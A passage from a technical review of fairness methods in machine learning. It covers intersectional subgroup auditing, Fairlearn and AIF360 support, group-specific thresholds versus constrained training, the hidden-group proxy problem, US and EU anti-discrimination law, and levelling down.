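According to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*, the library's two reductions handle several classes only under bounded group loss, so an analyst who wants men and women to receive each size of loan equally often would have to write the constraints. A dependence penalty avoids most of this work, because HSIC can compare people's whole lists of class probabilities. But as with two classes, equal average probabilities across groups don't guarantee equal decisions once the model picks the most likely class.

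### Age and other continuous attributes

Weight tables and constraints on group rates both require dividing people into groups. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the sensitive attribute takes a small number of values, so an analyst who wants to protect people of all ages must first divide them into age bins. The choice of bins affects the result. Suppose a lender's approval rate falls steadily from 80% at age 20 to 20% at age 60, and applicants are spread evenly over those ages. With two bins divided at 40, the average rates are 65% and 35%, a gap of 30 points. With four ten-year bins, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups is 45 points.

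Wide bins can also hide discrimination completely. If the lender approves everyone in their twenties and fifties and rejects everyone in their thirties and forties, both halves have an approval rate of 50%.

Covariance can use age in years without bins, and the constraint stays convex for a linear classifier. But it detects only a steady rise or fall with age. In the last example the covariance is zero because approval is symmetric around 40. HSIC needs only a measure of how similar two ages are, and with a suitable kernel it would detect the pattern. HGR would also detect it, because it can transform age in any way. MMD compares one group with another, so it still needs bins.

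### Fair by each attribute, unfair to combinations

A classifier can be fair by gender and by race but unfair to some combinations of the two. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly by race and, independently, by gender, and a classifier that accepts every black man and white woman but rejects every black woman and white man. It still accepts 50% of men, women, black people and white people.

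Separate constraints on sex and race would allow this classifier, and so would some dependence penalties. If HSIC measures the similarity of two people by counting the attributes they share, the penalty is the sum of one penalty for race and one for sex, and both are zero here. If two people count as similar only when all their attributes match, the penalty is positive. A related problem can arise in neural networks without anyone constructing it. In the chest X-ray tests, gaps between age groups grew after a penalty was applied to the gap between men and women.

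The obvious remedy, treating every combination of attributes as a separate group, doubles the number of groups with each added two-valued attribute, so the groups soon become very small. The table assumes 10,000 people, independent attributes, a positive label for 20% of people and a classifier that selects half of everyone.

| Group | Share of the previous row | People | Positive labels | Standard error of the selection rate |
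|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | 10% | 1,000 | 200 | 1.6 points |
| … who are women | 50% | 500 | 100 | 2.2 points |
| … and over 60 | 20% | 100 | 20 | 5 points |
| … and disabled | 10% | 10 | 2 | 16 points |

The last group is almost useless for reweighing. If only one of its ten members has a positive label, that person gets a weight of 2 and represents all of the group's positives. About one in nine groups of this size would have no positive labels, so there would be nobody to give extra weight to. Groups this small can arise by default, because AIF360's newer reweighing interface crosses all the protected attributes in the dataset unless the analyst picks some.

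If a dependence penalty is estimated on batches of 1,024 people, each batch would contain about one member of the last group. The reduction can handle the number of groups, since going from two groups to the 16 that four attributes produce roughly doubles the bound on the number of rounds. But its guarantee on new data becomes very loose for a group of 10. Grid search fails because 16 groups give the grid 15 dimensions, and AIF360 tries ten points in total by default.

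### The auditing game

Kearns and colleagues avoid listing the groups. They measure the unfairness of a classifier to a subgroup as

(subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate|

and require this to be at most γ for every subgroup in a large family. For false-positive rates, the share counts only members with a negative label. In the example with black men and white women, each of the four combinations scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

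Multiplying by subgroup size makes it possible to check the requirement. With d attributes there are 2^d subgroups, but the amount of data needed to estimate this measure for all of them grows only in proportion to d. However, the weighting gives small groups little protection. With γ = 0.01, the selection rate of a subgroup with 10% of the population can differ from the overall rate by up to 10 percentage points. For a subgroup with 1% of the population, the limit is 100 points, so the requirement does not constrain its selection rate.

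Finding the subgroup with the worst score is a learning problem. If a rule based only on race, sex and age predicts who gets accepted, the people it picks out have an unusual selection rate. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is as hard as "agnostic learning", which means finding the best rule in a family when none may fit perfectly. No known algorithm is always fast at this, even for simple families such as combinations of attribute values. Ordinary learning methods often work well in practice, but an audit that uses one can miss a subgroup, so finding no violation doesn't prove there is none.

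Training is a game between a Learner and an Auditor:

1. The Learner trains a classifier that balances error against unfairness to the subgroups found so far.
2. The Auditor looks for the subgroup that the average of all the classifiers so far treats worst, and adds it to the list.

The reduction keeps a multiplier for every group, which is impractical with hundreds of thousands of groups, whereas the Auditor only has to find one subgroup per round. Kearns and colleagues give two versions. One provably gets close to the best solution in a polynomial number of rounds, but each round takes a lot of computation. The other is simpler and has faster rounds, but it is guaranteed to converge only in the limit.

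Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested the simpler version with linear classifiers and false-positive rates. The subgroups were all those that a linear rule on the protected attributes can define. As the last column below shows, one of the datasets would have too many combinations of attribute values to list, even if each attribute had only two values.

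| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Average records per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (sample) | 2,021 | 3 | 253 |
| Law students (sample) | 2,053 | 4 | 128 |
| School students | 396 | 5 | 12 |
| Communities and crime | 1,994 | 18 | 0.008 |

The algorithm usually converged, and it made the classifiers much fairer to subgroups with a mild loss of accuracy. The older reduction, applied to each attribute separately, often left substantial unfairness to subgroups, so the problem occurs in real data as well as in invented examples. All these results are for the training data. With 396 students and five attributes, the gaps on new students could be quite different.

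The main drawback is the number of rounds needed. A tutorial notebook for the AIF360 version, *demo gerryfair.ipynb*, uses 500 rounds and describes this as an order of magnitude fewer than the empirical study needed. Each round is fast when both players use linear regression, as they did in that study, but thousands of rounds would take a long time with a slower learner. AIF360 runs only ten rounds by default, so an analyst who keeps the default should audit the result separately before relying on it.

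### What the libraries support

According to Fairlearn's current documentation, all its methods for reducing unfairness accept attributes with more than two values, and several attributes at once. Defrance and colleagues had found it unclear which attributes Fairlearn supported. The table summarises the documentation of Fairlearn 0.14.0, released in June 2026, and AIF360, last released in April 2024.

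| Method | Several classes | Regression | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn, reductions | bounded group loss only | bounded group loss | any number |
| Fairlearn, adversarial training | not stated | demographic parity, equalized odds | any number |
| Fairlearn, Correlation Remover | yes, ignores labels | yes, ignores labels | any number |
| AIF360, reweighing (newer interface) | yes | no | all combinations |
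| AIF360, reweighing (original interface) | no | no | one privileged and one unprivileged set |
| AIF360, grid search | not stated | bounded group loss | not stated |
| AIF360, prejudice remover | no | no | one attribute |
| AIF360, auditing game | no | no | all linear subgroups |

Neither library lists the 40-threshold method for statistical parity. Someone who needs parity in regression can use Fairlearn's adversarial training, which requires a neural network, or write a dependence penalty.

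### Models without an ordinary training run

Some classifiers never train on the analyst's data. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that has been trained on many other datasets. It takes the analyst's labelled examples and the new cases as input and predicts the missing labels without changing its parameters. A language model can similarly classify people from a prompt containing a few examples or only instructions.

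When the model's parameters are fixed, a penalty or constraint cannot change them, and there is no training loss to reweight. The analyst can still change the examples. Resampling, massaging and Correlation Remover all produce an ordinary dataset that the model can use. The analyst can also leave sex out of the examples, but the other features may still reveal it, as with any classifier.

Fairlearn accepts any model with functions for fitting and predicting, or a wrapper that provides them, but the reduction also relies on passing weights to the learner. A wrapper that ignores these weights can do serious harm. With the ten applicants and a surcharge of 1.2, the reduction labels all five men negative and all five women positive, and uses weights between 0.2 and 2.2 to set how much each label matters. Without the weights, the model is trained to accept women and reject men.

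Repeating examples in proportion to their weights would avoid this. An applicant with a weight of 2.2 would appear 11 times for each time one with a weight of 0.2 appears. The copies would take up much of the prompt, and 11 identical examples may not influence the model 11 times as much as one. The reduction's guarantees wouldn't apply, so the analyst would have to measure the gap between groups on the final predictions.

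An analyst with access to a language model's parameters can fine-tune it with a penalty or constraint, subject to the same limits as with any large pretrained network. Retraining only the last layer, as Mao and colleagues did with image networks, may also work, since it needs only the model's internal representation of each case. A company that uses a language model only through a provider's interface usually can't do either, and can work only with the examples, the instructions and any scores the interface returns.

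## Comparison with group-specific thresholds

A company that sees only a model's scores can't add a penalty or a constraint to the training, but it can still choose a separate threshold for each group. Many researchers have assumed that more elaborate methods do better than thresholds. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still says that methods that change the training typically give the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Cruz and Hardt, however, found that no method beat thresholds on US census data, as mentioned in the first section.

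### Two errors in earlier comparisons

In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) trained neural networks on the census income data with the fairness libraries' default settings. Their results illustrate how a comparison can go wrong. AUC again measures how well a model ranks people.

| Method | Accuracy | Selection gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.6% | 26.0 points | 0.843 |
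| Disparate impact remover | 82.5% | 16.4 points | 0.850 |
| Adversarial training | 82.0% | 9.0 points | 0.847 |
| Group-specific thresholds | 79.3% | 0.5 points | 0.843 |

Adversarial training's apparent advantage of 2.7 points of accuracy over group-specific thresholds is misleading, because it leaves a gap of 9 points between groups while the thresholds leave almost none. Earlier studies often made the same error of comparing accuracy at different gaps, because the standard threshold algorithm aims for exact equality and popular software had no version that allowed some slack.

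The other error is to compare methods that start from different models. Adversarial training is more accurate here than the ordinary network that produced the scores for thresholding. Limiting a gap between groups shouldn't make a classifier more accurate when the labels are the same, so the adversarial network probably learned better scores.

Goethals and colleagues add that methods often select very different numbers of people. On these data, the share selected ranged from 0.5% to 39.3%, while 23.9% of people had high incomes. An employer with a fixed number of vacancies could not use a method at either extreme.

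### Thresholds with slack, and unprocessing

To allow slack, Cruz and Hardt turn the choice of thresholds into a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Each threshold gives a group one false-positive rate and one true-positive rate. Choosing at random between two thresholds gives any point in between, so the pairs of rates available to a group form a convex region. The program picks one point for each group to minimise

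Σ_a [P(A = a, Y = 0) · FPR_a + P(A = a, Y = 1) · (1 − TPR_a)]

which is the overall error, on the condition that no two groups differ by more than r in either rate. When r = 0, all groups must share a single point. This can force every group but one to accept a worse combination of rates than its own scores allow, usually with some decisions made at random. In one of their examples, a slack of 5 points removed the need for randomness.

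"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" introduces "unprocessing" to compare methods that start from different models. Unprocessing takes a model trained for fairness and chooses the group thresholds that maximise its accuracy, with no limit on the gap. The resulting accuracy measures how good the model's scores are without the fairness requirement. Two fairness-trained models with different gaps are hard to compare directly, but their unprocessed versions can be compared on accuracy alone. The analyst can then take the more accurate model and set its group thresholds to meet whatever gap is acceptable.

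Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model, because ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated within each group. This means that in each group, about 60% of the people with a score of 60% have a positive label. The most accurate threshold is then 50% for every group.

### The test on 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt combined four ordinary learners (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods. Learned fair representations and Fairlearn's Correlation Remover alter the data, while exponentiated gradient, grid search and FairGBM alter the training. Some combinations don't work. For example, FairGBM requires boosting. This left 20 setups, including the four learners without a fairness method.

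The main data came from the 2018 American Community Survey and covered five prediction tasks: income, commuting time, public health insurance, change of address and employment. Each dataset had between 0.6 and 2.3 million people. The study ran every task with four racial groups and again with only the two largest. An eleventh test used a survey of medical spending that covered 49,075 people in three groups. In each test, every pairing was trained 50 times with randomly chosen settings, for a total of 11,000 models. The criterion was equalized odds, measured as the gap between the two groups that differed most.

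For each test, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data, picked the most accurate, and set group-specific thresholds on its scores for a range of permitted gaps. On test data, this model matched or beat all the others at every gap, within the 95% confidence intervals.

Exponentiated gradient and FairGBM gave the best results of the methods that alter training, and neither consistently beat the other. Cruz is also FairGBM's lead author, which makes the finding more credible. The methods that alter the data did poorly. Learned fair representations could reach small gaps, but only by losing a lot of accuracy.

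In the main tests with four groups, plain boosting produced the best scores for income and health insurance. Boosting on data from the Correlation Remover was best for commuting time and employment, and boosting with grid search was best for change of address. Fairness methods can therefore still be useful during training, but where they helped, they did so by making the scores more accurate, and thresholds could then set the gap. Some of these methods use far more computation than a single ordinary run, which may be why their scores were better.

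On the income data, models trained with exponentiated gradient or FairGBM covered much the same range of accuracy and gap as ordinary models after unprocessing. So both kinds of training seem to produce similar scores and differ mainly in the threshold for acceptance.

Theory gives some reason to expect this. Hardt, Price and Srebro proved that if a score is close to the best possible in squared error, thresholds on it perform close to the best possible classifier under equalized odds. Boosting on large tables of census data probably produces a score that is close enough. Other researchers have constructed examples in which thresholds do worse, but this did not happen in any of the 11 tests.

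### Training time

On the income data, exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long as plain boosting. On other datasets, exponentiated gradient and grid search took ten to a hundred times as long. FairGBM added relatively little time, and the methods that alter the data stayed within the same order of magnitude as plain boosting. Solving the linear program for the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

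The reductions also needed more memory, and Cruz and Hardt gave them 64 GB per run instead of the usual minimum of 16 GB. Half of all runs finished within 10.3 minutes, but the slow ones raised the average to 112 minutes. The whole study used 20,526 hours of processor time.

These times are for one model. An analyst who wants results at gaps of 1, 2, 5 and 10 points has to run a constrained method at least four times, but with group-specific thresholds can train one model and do four short calculations.

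### What the test leaves out

The main limitation of this comparison is that group-specific thresholds require each person's group at decision time. FairGBM and the reductions don't, so part of the thresholds' advantage may come from this extra information.

The study also left out reweighing, the covariance constraint and all dependence penalties, and used only equalized odds. The result probably extends to demographic parity, because that case has a simple proof, described below. It may not extend to images or text. In Veldanda and colleagues' tests on photographs, thresholds worked better on a network trained with MinDiff and early stopping than on an ordinary one. This fits the idea that better scores matter most, but it also means that adding thresholds to an ordinary network may not be enough.

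Some of the tests also left little for any method to correct. With only two groups, the most accurate model's gap was below 1 point for employment and change of address. On income, the gap was 16 points with two groups and 38 with four. The medical survey's smaller sample gave wide confidence intervals, so a real difference between methods could have gone unnoticed.

### Benchmarks that rank the methods differently

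In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) tested ten methods, including thresholds and several of the penalties that Cruz and Hardt left out. All used neural networks. One task was to predict who has public health insurance, with sex, age and race as sensitive attributes. They measured how far any group's selection rate was from the overall rate, as a percentage of the overall rate.

When every group had to be within 30% of the overall rate on each attribute, only group-specific thresholds and exponentiated gradient met the limit. Thresholds had an accuracy of 78.3%, close to the ordinary model's 78.8%, while exponentiated gradient had 72.3%. With a limit of 10%, accuracy fell to 77.5% for thresholds and 49.6% for exponentiated gradient. None of the penalties met either limit, probably because they equalise average probabilities but leave the decisions unequal.

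The ranking reversed when the benchmark measured scores instead of decisions. One of the fairret projection penalties met every limit on average scores and kept the ordinary model's AUC of 81.2%. Group-specific thresholds had an AUC of about 68% to 70%, because they return only yes or no and so can't rank the people they accept. The better method therefore depends on whether an organisation automates the decision or passes scores to a human decision-maker.

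Exponentiated gradient did much worse here than in the 11,000-model test. Its accuracy stayed at 72.3% even at the loosest limits, so the fairness requirement can't fully explain the difference. The learner is a more likely cause, since the method's good results in the 11,000-model test came with boosted trees.

Biased labels can also reverse a ranking. In another test, Defrance and colleagues trained models on people's guesses about how 856 pupils would do at school, then measured accuracy against both the guesses and the pupils' actual results. Fairer models were less accurate on the guesses but more accurate on the results, and methods with a better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the results. When labels record somebody's judgement, the advice to threshold the most accurate model may therefore favour the model that best reproduces the assessor's bias.

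Agarwal and colleagues found in 2018 that thresholds sometimes gave a higher error than the reduction at a similar gap. They used smaller datasets and thresholds set for exact equality, which may explain the difference.

### When decisions can't use the group

Many organisations are allowed to use group membership when training a classifier but not when making decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that training methods designed for this situation, such as the covariance constraint, indirectly reintroduce different treatment of the groups.

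Group-specific thresholds are provably optimal for demographic parity if the analyst knows everyone's true chance p of a positive label. Accepting someone is correct with probability p, and rejecting them is correct with probability 1 − p. Once each group's selection rate is fixed, the most accurate rule therefore accepts the people with the highest p in each group, because replacing any of them with someone from the same group who has a lower p would reduce expected accuracy. A threshold on p for each group selects these people.

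A classifier that doesn't receive the group as an input has to infer it from other features. If those features determine the group exactly, a flexible enough classifier can reproduce the two thresholds. Usually they predict it only partly, so the classifier can favour people outside the intended group.

Lipton and colleagues invented hiring records for 2,000 people. Past hiring depended only on years of experience, and men averaged 11 years while women averaged 5. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. A classifier trained with the covariance constraint hired women at 105% of the men's rate, partly by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old process would have hired about 99% of the time, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience to have been hired before.

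The same thing happens in the best possible classifier of this kind. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) shows that the common fairness gaps remain linear in the classifier's decisions when the group is hidden. For demographic parity between men and women, it follows that the most accurate rule accepts a person with features x when

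P(Y = 1 | x) > ½ + t · [P(man | x) / P(man) − P(woman | x) / P(woman)]

where t depends on how small the gap has to be. Suppose half the applicants are women and t is 0.1. Somebody whose features suggest a 90% chance of being a man needs a 66% chance of being suitable. Somebody whose features suggest a 10% chance of being a man needs only 34%. These thresholds apply whatever the person's actual sex, so a short-haired woman faces the stricter one. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) reports that later work proved the general claim for classification, that fair predictions of this kind rely implicitly on an estimate of the group.

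A second experiment used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme at a US university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by changing 25% of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The other features predicted sex only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.59). The classifier trained with the covariance constraint rejected 43 test applicants whom the ordinarily trained classifier admitted, and five of them were women. The women's admission rate rose from 71.4% of the men's to 77.6%, the highest the method could reach. Group-specific thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, a negligible difference, but they could also reach about 100% while losing less than one more percentage point of accuracy.

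They repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The ratio below is the protected group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's. The group-specific thresholds give the same accuracy as the constrained classifier.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, constraint | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, constraint | Ratio, thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 85% | 85% | 31% | 29% | 53% |
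| Bank marketing | 89% | 89% | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit default | 82% | 74% | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employees leaving | 87% | 86% | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customers leaving | 80% | 79% | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The census income result seems to understate how well the constraint works. In Zafar and colleagues' tests on a version of these data, the ratio reached 100% on the training data at zero covariance. Something in the set-up or the solver probably kept the constraint from taking full effect here.

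### Objections to the proxy argument

Reordering people within a group is a fault only if the original order was right. Goethals and colleagues prove that thresholds can recover the best fair decisions if and only if the biased scores still rank people correctly within each group. If an assessor marked down women with career breaks, the ranking among women would be wrong and no threshold could repair it. But the training methods in their study don't detect this kind of bias, so any improvement in the ranking would be accidental. On the census income data, adversarial training reversed the order of about 11% of pairs of women. Some of these reversals probably come from retraining alone, since a new random seed also changes people's scores.

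Group-specific thresholds can also be inconsistent, giving different decisions to people who are alike in everything but their group, as Benítez-Peña and colleagues illustrate. In the hiring example, the constrained classifier always gives the same decision to a man and a woman with the same experience and the same hair, but thresholds may not.

An employer could also leave out hair length, which would prevent the strangest decisions but remove much of the information the classifier uses to satisfy the constraint. If experience were the only feature, men would pass any useful cut-off more often than women, and parity would require hiring everybody or nobody. Lipton and colleagues warn that this gives developers a reason to add features that predict the group but not the outcome. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) criticises the incentives such classifiers create for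 applicants. A university using one would favour people in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over people in male-dominated ones such as machine learning, which might reinforce the divide.

Applying thresholds to predicted groups may not make decisions fair across the real groups. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives counterexamples in which predictions are fair across the predicted groups but not across the real ones. In a simpler example, a model predicts the sex of 100 men and 100 women and is right about 80 of each. An employer selects 50 men from the 100 people predicted to be men, and 30 women and 20 men from the 100 predicted to be women. The selection rate is 50% in both predicted groups, but the real rates are 70% for men and 30% for women.

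Group-specific thresholds are optimal but may be illegal, which is the strongest reason to use these training methods instead.

### What the law allows

In US hiring, Section 703(l) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, added in 1991, explicitly forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on these grounds, among others, in any aspect of a credit transaction. Neither statute specifically addresses models that use the group in training but not in prediction. Such models aren't automatically lawful. Lipton and colleagues note that US law also treats intentional discrimination through proxies as disparate treatment. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give less priority to enforcing rules against unequal outcomes,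 but it left the statutes unchanged.

EU directives forbid direct discrimination by sex or ethnic origin in employment and in access to goods and services, but they let member states take positive action for disadvantaged groups. That exception is narrow in hiring. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave posts to adequately qualified candidates of the under-represented sex ahead of better-qualified ones. A lower threshold for one sex could have the same effect. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity in training and testing when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards, but it does not create an exception to the discrimination directives.

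### Parity by making a group worse off

Whichever method an analyst uses, they can't tell from a small gap alone who gained and who lost. The employer in the ten-applicant example accepted four of five men and two of five women. It could reach parity by rejecting two more men, accepting two more women, or rejecting one more man and accepting one more woman. All three options agree with 80% of the original decisions, but they accept four, eight and six people respectively.

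Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" to mean closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. In cancer screening, this could mean missing more cancers among white patients so that the rate matches the one for Black patients. They explain that maximising accuracy encourages levelling down because changing doubtful predictions near the threshold loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some. Raising only the worse-off group's rate would mean changing less doubtful predictions, which would lose more accuracy.

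When Fairlearn's introductory example, which uses exponentiated gradient on the census income data, was run with slightly larger decision trees, the constrained rate rose for the worse-off group and fell for the better-off group. This happened under demographic parity, equal true-positive rates and equal true-negative rates. AIF360's reweighing had the same effect on German credit records. Thresholds chosen for accuracy also have this effect, so these results don't favour one family of methods over another.

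*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) found that existing fairness methods made image classifiers less accurate for every group, including the worst-off. On CelebA, a stronger penalty on the equal-opportunity gap lowered both the gap and the accuracy for the worst group. As with MinDiff, there was almost no gap left on the training data for the penalty to reduce. But a random classifier has no gap, so making predictions worse for everyone can still shrink the gap on new photographs. Adding varied synthetic photographs of whichever group had the worst results was the only method tested that improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group.

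The pattern differs for tabular data. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied eight methods to 32 combinations of dataset, sensitive attribute and learner. Across the 256 cases, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 164 and fell in 8, while the favoured group's fell in 133 and rose in 19. The table shows average selection rates for three of the methods. The post-processing method changes some decisions at random to equalise error rates.

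| Method | Favoured group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.9% | 34.8% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 35.4% |
| Reweighing | 44.6% | 38.5% |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 46.5% | 39.2% |

Reweighing lowered the favoured group's results slightly more than it raised the other group's, and adversarial training narrowed the gap mostly by lowering the favoured group's results. These findings differ from the image results partly because models rarely fit tabular labels perfectly, which leaves a gap for training to reduce, and partly because the studies used different measures. Zietlow and colleagues looked mainly at each group's accuracy, while Chen and colleagues looked at selection rates and error rates. A group's selection rate can rise while the predictions about its members get worse.

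Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum, for example that a test must find at least 85% of cancers in every group. Lowering one group's rate doesn't help meet this minimum. With group-specific thresholds, an analyst can lower the cut-off for the disadvantaged group and keep the other group's cut-off unchanged. Chen and colleagues similarly applied the best of their eight methods only to members of the disadvantaged group. That group kept its gains and the favoured group lost nothing, while the overall selection rate was only about one percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone. But this also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, so it faces the same legal limits as group-specific thresholds.
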